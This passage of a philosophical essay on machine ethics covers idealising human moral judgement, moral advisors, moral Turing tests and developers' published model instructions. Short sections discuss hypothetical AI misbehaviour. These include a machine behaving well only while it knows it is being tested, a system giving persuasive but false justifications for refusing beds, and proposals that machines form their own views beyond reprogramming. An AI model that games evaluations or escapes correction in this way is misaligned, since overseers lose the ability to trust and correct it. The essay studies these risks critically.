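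Participants differed in how they reasoned as well as in what they valued. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people survive five to ten years on dialysis on average. Some gave priority to patients with dependants, regardless of how many they had. Others ignored small differences.

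A weighted sum can mispredict the choices of people who care whether a patient has dependants but not how many. Suppose a woman gives a patient 3 points for having any dependants and 1 point for each year of waiting. A patient with one child who has waited five years scores 8, and a patient with four children who has waited three years scores 6, so she chooses the first. A model that gives 1 point per dependant and 1 point per year of waiting scores them 6 and 7, so it chooses the second.

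Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of some decisions. The interviews may exaggerate how unsettled people usually are, because two of the three comparisons were ones on which people in an earlier study had often changed their answers. But changes of mind matter for this method in particular, because they can have different causes. If someone reverses a verdict because they have thought harder, the second answer is closer to their idealised judgement, whereas if the reversal is random, neither answer is better. A program given only the two conflicting choices can't distinguish these cases.

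There are also reasons not to take the interviews too literally. Goldberg's formulas predicted diagnoses better than the psychologists they came from, although they left out whatever was subtle in the psychologists' thinking. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. So a weighted sum might predict kidney choices well even if people say they don't think that way. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also have to know which reasons produced a choice before they can remove the bad ones.

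*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) responds to this problem by building models from the rules of thumb that people report. In studies of kidney allocation with 15 and 40 participants, these models achieved high accuracy and gave more insight into how people decide than the alternatives did. Accuracy was measured against the choices people made, so a model that reproduced their mistakes would count as accurate.

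### Moral advisors and their critics

The surgeon's second opinion is an example of an artificial moral advisor, a program that recommends what to do and leaves the decision to its user. Slides published by the National Academies describe one in which the user trains and corrects a model of her own morality when she has time to think. Under pressure, she can ask it what her "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would consider right.

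The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a more general advisor, based on Firth's observer. It would be consistent, unemotional and impartial unless its user told it otherwise, but it would start from the user's principles instead of working out its own. It might tell a user who wanted to become more altruistic to give away most of her disposable income. She could then do so, or decide that she was less altruistic than she had thought. Moral experts would also set basic limits, such as never recommending theft or killing.

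Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal rests on a mistaken view of human psychology. The proposal assumes that each user has one fairly stable set of values, which biases prevent her from following. Liu and colleagues think people form their values as they need them and change them in response to events. Someone who watched the video of George Floyd's murder might have cared more about racial justice the next day than when she set up her advisor. In their view this flexibility is partly a strength, because people meet situations that their principles don't cover. They think a more limited advisor for one kind of decision is more realistic, which supports starting with kidneys.

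Basic limits can also conflict with what users reasonably want. A rule against racial discrimination might stop the advisor from helping someone who prefers to buy from minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such conflicts to be rare, while Liu and colleagues think moral values conflict every day.

Users may also get worse at moral judgement if they stop practising it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think critics exaggerate this danger and that fewer moral mistakes would be worth the risk. But a study from their own group, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason for caution. Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, then gave them a random assessment of their morality and said it came from an AI. Participants told that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy in 20 kidney decisions.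 So an advisor that claims to know a surgeon's real values could change them. If the advisor is then trained on the surgeon's later choices, its original assessment will appear to have been correct.

### Who chooses the corrections

People disagree about what counts as bias or ignorance, even though everyone opposes both. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they don't impose a standard from outside, because most people already criticise moral judgements that rest on ignorance, confusion or prejudice, at least when other people make them. Correcting a person's judgements for these faults therefore applies her own standard to them.

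This works well for the accompanied patients in the hospital, because the doctors themselves say that a relative's presence shouldn't count. It works less well for a criminal record, which some people in the kidney surveys consider relevant and others consider an unfair reason to refuse treatment. It also works badly for emotion, because Greene might want to remove the horror people feel in the footbridge case, while Berker might want to keep it.

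Even correcting people's factual beliefs can be controversial. To show how extrapolation could reduce disagreement, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their wishes may become more alike. But neither man would accept this as a neutral correction, and any agreement would result largely from the programmer's decision that both are wrong.

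A cautious designer could apply only the corrections that nearly everyone accepts, and show how each disputed correction would change the result. The surgeon might learn that his model prefers patient A if criminal records count and patient B if they don't. He would still have to choose between them, but he would know that the choice depended on whether criminal records should count.

### Whether better judges would agree

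Full information would settle disputes that rest on factual mistakes. But if Moore thinks that people who have already lived eighty years have a weaker claim to a bed, she could know everything Firth's observer knows and still think so.

Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how much people's values would converge. Yudkowsky's proposal handles this by having the machine act on what people would agree about. That might be enough for a machine deciding whether to prevent an epidemic, but the hospital has to give its last bed to somebody. Doing nothing also affects who gets the bed, since whoever is already in it usually stays.

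Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg first build a model for each person, so that any remaining disagreement is visible, and then combine the models if a group needs one answer. They say there are several competing ways to combine the models, and it isn't clear which is best. Idealising judgement therefore doesn't settle whose judgement to follow when people disagree, though the remaining disputes should at least be free of simple mistakes.

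### Whether the starting point fixes the result

When a principle and a verdict conflict, people tend to give up whichever they hold less firmly. Suppose Shah is surest that a patient should never lose a hospital bed because of age, and Moore is surest that beds should go where they do the most good. Both consider a 20-year-old who could live for decades and a 90-year-old who has a month left even with treatment. Moore sees the case as further support for her principle. Shah may keep hers by saying that only the short time left matters here, not age. They can go through hundreds of cases this way and both reach consistent views without coming any closer to agreement.

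The same could be true of a consistent slaveholder, or of a whole society. Street's reply to realists applies here too, since making mostly mistaken judgements consistent may not correct them.

Defenders of idealised judgement have two good answers. First, few people in history have had values both terrible and consistent, and most slaveholders' views contained plenty of factual errors and inconsistencies that idealisation could correct. Second, designers can begin with people whose starting points differ greatly. If Quakers, planters and slaves all reached the same view after learning the same facts, their agreement would be better evidence for it than one planter's idealised judgement, but designers would have to include the slaves. Agreement also can't expose an error that everyone starts with. For example, people may all give animals too little weight, and designers don't include animals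 among those whose judgement they idealise.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also treat their method's idealised verdicts only as evidence of what is right, and accept that even ideal observers could be mistaken.

### Which of the hospital's errors would go

The methods do different things to the errors in the doctors' files:

| Error | Explicit theory | Principle learned from ethicists | Idealised judgement |
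|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors are stricter at four in the morning | Goes | Goes | Goes, if the model separates tiredness from real reasons |
| Doctors think nobody over eighty survives | Goes, if the system has the right figures | Goes, if whoever scores the case has the right figures | Goes, if somebody thinks to test that belief |
| Doctors favour accompanied patients | Goes, unless having company predicts a better result | Goes, unless it influences the scores | Goes, if the doctors reject it and nothing else in the file gives it away |
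| Everyone shares a mistaken value | Goes only if the theory condemns it | Stays, if the ethicists share it | Stays, if it survives reflection |

An explicit theory has the best chance of handling the case in the last row because it can condemn something that almost everyone accepts. But a machine that follows a theory could also overrule people when they are right, as the averaging machine does when it lets ten patients die. A hospital can avoid that risk by using its doctors' idealised judgement if it thinks they make mistakes mostly because they are tired and badly informed. If it thinks their values are wrong, it would have to trust a theory over nearly everyone who works there.

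## Letting machines depart from human moral judgement

A moral theory can condemn what nearly everyone accepts, but people still have to choose the theory. A more radical plan is to let machines reach moral conclusions that no person has reached or chosen. This might remove errors that doctors, ethicists and philosophers all share. But people might not be able to tell whether a machine was correcting such an error or making a terrible new one.

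### Move 37

In 2016, the Google program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Rini writes that AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game stunned the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. Lee got up and left the room. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one.

Rini uses the match to set a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will outgrow human morality:

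1. If moral truth doesn't depend on human nature, a machine might become better than people at finding it, as AlphaGo became better at Go.
2. A better machine must disagree with people at some point, or there would be nothing to gain from it.
3. The disagreement will look like a mistake, because people will judge it by the views that the machine has left behind.
4. In Go, the rules define a win, so the result can vindicate a strange move. Morality has no agreed score, and people who already knew the right answers wouldn't need the machine.
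5. So people can't tell a machine that has surpassed them from one that has gone badly wrong, and while they still have the power to switch it off, they will do so in both cases.

Rini's example is a society of robots that show moral concern for people, other robots, most animals and sofas. They take as much care not to damage a sofa as people take with a baby. When people ask why, the robots' explanation makes no sense to them. Rini allows that the robots could be right.

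The problem is severe for sofas, but less so for moral improvements that people can reach in steps. In 1700, most Europeans would have found an abolitionist's views strange, but their descendants came to share them without any score to consult. People can often check a line of reasoning that they could never have found, as a student can follow a proof that took a mathematician ten years. But each step takes time, so a machine could bring its users along if its conclusions were one argument ahead of theirs, but would sound like the robots with their sofas if they were fifty arguments ahead.

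Some departures from human behaviour don't require superior moral insight. An essay published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on the internet and society, argues that machines more capable than people might have different moral duties. Nobody blames a driver who has half a second to react and swerves the wrong way, but a car that can compare every option in that time may not have the same excuse. People can check such a departure by asking whether the human behaviour is permitted only because humans are slow, tired or forgetful.

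### Raising a machine like a child

Rini also rejects the opposite policy of training machines to share human morality for ever. A machine that could reflect on its values might one day ask why people had made it that way, and the honest answer would be that doing so suited them. She thinks the machine would see this as oppression and suffer, because a useful machine would have to think as people do and so would understand resentment. This argument is weak, since one can understand a feeling without having it, as a doctor who has never given birth can understand labour pains.

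Rini's alternative is to treat machines as parents treat teenagers. The machines would start with human norms, because people won't allow anything else, and later form their own views. People would argue with them but not reprogram them, and would step in only to prevent obvious and immediate harm. The one condition is that the machines give intelligible reasons, meaning reasons a listener can see might move someone morally, even if they don't move the listener. Rini gives the example of a pianist with gangrene who would rather die than lose her hand. Many people would think the pianist was wrong, but they can see why the hand matters to her.

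The condition is too weak to stop a machine that is persuasive and wrong. Suppose the hospital's system starts refusing beds to patients who live alone. It explains that these patients often relapse after going home and need a second stay, which takes a bed from somebody else. Every doctor can see why that might matter, and the figures are correct. But the patients relapse because the hospital sends them home without arranging a nurse, who would cost less than the second stay. The explanation passes Rini's test, as the defence of slavery that the Liverpool clerk heard in 1800 would have. The harm is also neither obvious nor immediate, because each refused patient appears to die of an illness.

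The condition gives less protection the better a machine can argue for false conclusions. Suppose a machine departs from human judgement 1,000 times, is right in 100 of those cases, and can give intelligible reasons for 90 of the 100. If it can also give them for 60 per cent of the 900 wrong departures, people will let through 90 right conclusions and 540 wrong ones. Asking for reasons will have raised the share of right conclusions only from 10 to 14 per cent. If the machine could defend only 5 per cent of its wrong departures, people would let through 90 right conclusions and 45 wrong ones, so two thirds would be right.

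In the experiments, GPT-4o moved people towards judging by moral rules or by consequences, depending on its instructions. This suggests that current models are nearer the first case, since they can argue well for whichever side they are given.

The comparison with children also ignores differences in power. Parents can accept that a child may grow up with terrible opinions, partly because one adult has limited power to act on them and will meet many people who disagree. Any new opinions the hospital's system formed would take effect in sixty hospitals the same day.

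### Asking people to mark the answers

If reasons aren't enough, people could test the machine. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversations are only about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell it from the person.

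Because talking well about morality differs from acting well, Allen and colleagues also suggested giving the judge descriptions of morally significant actions by a person and a machine. A machine could fail either test by doing better than a person would, so they proposed a comparative version in which the judge decides which of the two is more moral. All these versions rely on the judge's own view of what is moral.

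In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that a test based on imitation is open to deception and poor reasoning. They prefer verification, in which engineers design a system so that outsiders can see which norms it represents and how it uses them to reach a decision. The Andersons' rule about challenging a patient's refusal nearly meets this standard, because a doctor can read it. A large language model doesn't, because nobody wrote down its norms in a form an inspector could look up. Verification shows only that a machine follows its norms, which may be mistaken. Bohn, among others, still defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*.

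In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified moral Turing test. They showed nearly 300 American adults ten pairs of passages about whether and why an act was wrong, with one passage in each pair written by a university undergraduate and the other by GPT-4. Without knowing this, participants rated the model's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. When then asked which passages came from a computer, they did better than chance. The model therefore passed the comparative test, which requires answers rated at least as highly as a human's, but failed the original, which requires that people can't tell the two apart. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports the worry that people could more readily accept harmful guidance from a model because its moral reasoning seems better than a human's.

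In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance.

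Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is what the researchers measured. The 50 dilemmas had no answer key, so a rating of "correct" meant that the rater agreed with the advice or found it convincing.

Raters may also have been responding to the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the higher ratings to style. It is easy to write better than undergraduates who are briefly explaining why something is wrong. Appiah is harder to match, but a newspaper columnist also has to entertain his readers, and the raters weren't scoring him on that. Knowing the source also matters, since Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust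 a human moral adviser more than an AI one when the advice is identical.

Even better-controlled ratings would be the wrong evidence for a machine meant to improve on its raters' moral judgement. If all the raters share a moral error, they will rate a machine that repeats it above one that corrects it. Raters in a slaveholding town would have preferred the adviser who defended slavery most thoughtfully. High ratings are decent evidence that a model can express what people already believe, or would believe after a minute's thought, but they can't show that the model is right where people would still disagree with it.

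### Tests that don't ask for approval

Some researchers now want to test how a model reaches a moral verdict as well as whether people like the verdict. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. Because a model may have learned to imitate moral reasoning without using it to reach its answers, they recommend tests designed to expose imitation.

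The hospital could try this on its own system. Suppose the system refuses a man a bed and gives his 5 per cent chance of benefiting as the reason. A tester raises the chance to 60 per cent and changes nothing else. If the system still refuses, the low chance wasn't what caused the refusal. The tester then restores the original figure and changes the man's surname, which should make no difference. These tests can help catch a machine that invents justifications, as Greene thinks people often do. But the tester has to decide beforehand which features ought to matter, so the robots who cared about sofas would fail even if they had discovered something true.

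Evidence that a machine judges better than people would have to come from something other than people's present moral opinions. If a surprising verdict rests on a factual claim, people can check the claim, as the hospital could have checked why patients who live alone relapse. If it rests on values, they could have another machine argue the opposite case equally well, and see whether people who strongly disagreed at first still end up agreeing months later. Such agreement would be some evidence of better judgement, though it wouldn't expose a bias they all started with.

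Researchers could also train a machine only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it worked out that slavery was wrong. The historical models in *ProgressGym* are unsuitable for this test because they learned from modern text first. Even if the machine succeeded, the result would show only that it had anticipated present-day morality, which may also contain errors.

Also, a machine that behaves well in tests might not behave well afterwards. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, compares such a machine to a child who behaves well at home and at school and then leaves for college. A machine that understands it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test ends, whatever its goals are.

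### Whether intelligence would bring morality with it

These tests matter because a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be good. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass people at moral thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motivations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them.

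In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that even the paperclip machine might turn out to be ethical.

1. Any complex goal is too detailed to program in advance. "Make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if no paper is left to hold.
2. So the machine has to learn what its goal is. It needs a standard for preferring one version of the goal to another, and if that standard were a further goal, the further goal would be its real one. Petersen proposes coherence instead, meaning that the machine's goals and its beliefs about the world should fit together.
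3. Coherence has to extend through time, because plans depend on a future self to carry them out.
4. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants. What unites them is the goal they pass on.
5. The same connection runs backwards to the people who built the machine. It will interpret its goal in the light of theirs, and so make paperclips that somebody can use.
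6. There is no sharp line between the builders' goals and other people's either. The machine will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly is ethical reasoning. The result resembles coherent extrapolated volition.

For the third step, he borrows a character from Street called Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will care and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Someone with goals like these ends up working against her own plans, and a machine that aims to carry out its plans will avoid having such goals.

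The fifth step is the weakest. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family farm can understand exactly what they wanted and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Knowing where a goal came from helps a machine interpret it, but doesn't give the machine a reason to serve the people who supplied it. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that somebody could coherently want to maximise suffering. Arvan adds that there are always many ways to make a set of beliefs coherent, including fascist ones.

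Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument doesn't cover machines with goals simple enough to program directly, which he thinks would still be very dangerous. In Petersen (2020), *Machines learning values*, he calls the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold" and argues for designing machines to learn values like ours. Even his 30 per cent would be hard to use, because people who met a superintelligent machine would still face Rini's problem of telling whether it was ethical.

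### Adam and the app

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) thinks the whole enterprise misunderstands ethics. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught people to do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam can't decide, so he asks an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its recommendation and sleeps well.

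Sparrow compares Adam with a man who uses an app to calculate compound interest and another who lets a good mechanic diagnose his car. Unlike Adam, these men aren't shallow, and they can reasonably say they weren't at fault if the advice turns out to be wrong. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about what *he* did to his father. Sparrow concludes that a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum doesn't.

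Sparrow also argues that the weight of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. Adam can learn something from a widow who once had to make the same decision that he couldn't learn from the same words on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face on which people could tell real remorse from pretence. Sparrow thinks it can be neither wise nor foolish, and that its advice is worth about as much as a book's. He therefore rejects training machines on ethics texts or on people's verdicts, and he would also reject Rini's hope that a machine might grow up.

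Sparrow has a good case about responsibility, since the hospital's managers can't excuse a wrongful refusal by saying that the system recommended it. He is less convincing about what machines can contribute. An anonymous pamphlet could change a reader's mind about slavery because its arguments were good and the reader could check them, even if the reader knew nothing about the author's life. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. Those differences may be what matters to a patient waiting for a bed, and we still have to decide which moral verdicts to build into the system.

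### Reasons to stay close to ordinary norms

People who doubt that ordinary morality is correct may still want machines to follow it, partly because it is predictable. In a hospital, nurses, patients and relatives can plan around a system that does what a decent doctor would do. Predictability also makes faults easier to see. If the system is meant to act only in expected ways, an unexpected action is a sign that something has broken, and somebody can investigate. People lose that signal if they have agreed that unexpected actions may be moral insights.

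Ordinary norms also have some legitimacy that a machine's private conclusions lack. The people who live under those norms have had some chance to argue about them, although slaves in 1800 had almost none.

Arvan also worries about machines that keep human morality but drop some of its faults, because faults can restrain one another. Someone convinced that the world would be better with half its population may be too lazy, frightened or fond of his neighbours to act on it. A machine without selfishness or weakness of will would lack these restraints. Arvan's example is the film villain Thanos, who kills half of all living things to make the universe sustainable and thinks his critics are merely biased towards the living.

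Letting machines depart from human moral judgement would also reduce people's freedom, even if the machines were right. Price and Vold, who want ethically superhuman machines for safety's sake, call this the "destination" problem. They point out that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as with the freedom to keep slaves or send children to work in factories. But machines with consistently better moral judgement might restrict people so smoothly that nobody noticed, leaving them in "a well-curated moral zoo". The loss would start small, with senior doctors losing some of their discretion over who gets treated.

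Conventional norms contain the errors everyone shares. In 1800, a machine that followed them would have kept a slave ship's accounts. One way to reduce this problem is to set different limits on what a machine may argue and what it may do. It could tell the ship's clerk that the trade is wrong and why, while leaving the decision to people. It could even refuse to keep the accounts, as a clerk can resign, without falsifying them or damaging the ship. But if every ship relied on the same machine, its refusal would end the trade overnight. That would have been wonderful in 1800, but the same power to stop an activity would be frightening if the machine were mistaken.

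### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published instructions that draw this kind of line in different places. The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to reach new and controversial conclusions when thinking about ethics. But Claude should keep a very strong default of behaving in conventional, expected ways and respecting values most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and exploitation. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should treat that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

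Anthropic also ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other ethical judgements, because imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken values that it can't detect. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it may not use deception or sabotage. If it comes to understand moral questions better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will persuade them by legitimate argument. This is close to the parenting Rini describes, except that Anthropic keeps the power to retrain Claude.

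OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, gives a model's own moral views less of a role. In the 2025 versions, a model works within a chain of command that runs from OpenAI's rules down to the user's requests. It must not adopt goals of its own, such as acting as an enforcer of morality. On contested moral questions, it should by default describe the main positions fairly. Where there is overwhelming agreement, as there is about genocide, it should give a clear answer.

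Like the Andersons, both companies use broad human agreement as a safeguard. So in a society that accepted slavery, neither document would have given a model much basis for acting against it, though Anthropic's would have left more room to say that slavery was wrong. The documents describe what the companies want, and a model can behave differently.

### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

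Even a developer who decides to follow ordinary human norms must choose which ones. People might have one view of how a person should act, another of how a machine should act, and a third of how an engineer should program the machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this on 1,002 American adults in August 2025. Each participant read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The versions differed only in how they described who was making the choice.

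| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants held the repairman and the robot to much the same standard, since the gap of 5.6 points in the second column could easily be chance. Mentioning the engineers made the clearest difference, lowering approval of the same robot doing the same thing by about 9 points on one question and 10 on the other. The engineers also got about 8 points less approval than the repairman on each question, but that difference is on the borderline of statistical significance. In every version, most participants still favoured diverting the train.

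Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and people may be stricter about policies. Or people may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all, and mentioning the engineers reminds them that somebody chose to do so. In participants' written explanations, which a language model sorted by theme, objections that robots aren't moral agents rose from 7.6 per cent for the plain robot to 12.4 per cent for the programmed one. The story didn't specify whether the engineers had written a rule or trained the robot on examples, and people might judge those differently.

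The hospital's own doctors could be split in the same way. A few more of them might agree to move a dying patient out of the last bed to save someone else than would agree that the company should program a system to do it in sixty hospitals. A system trained on their answers about what they would do themselves would sometimes do things that the same doctors think nobody should have built it to do.
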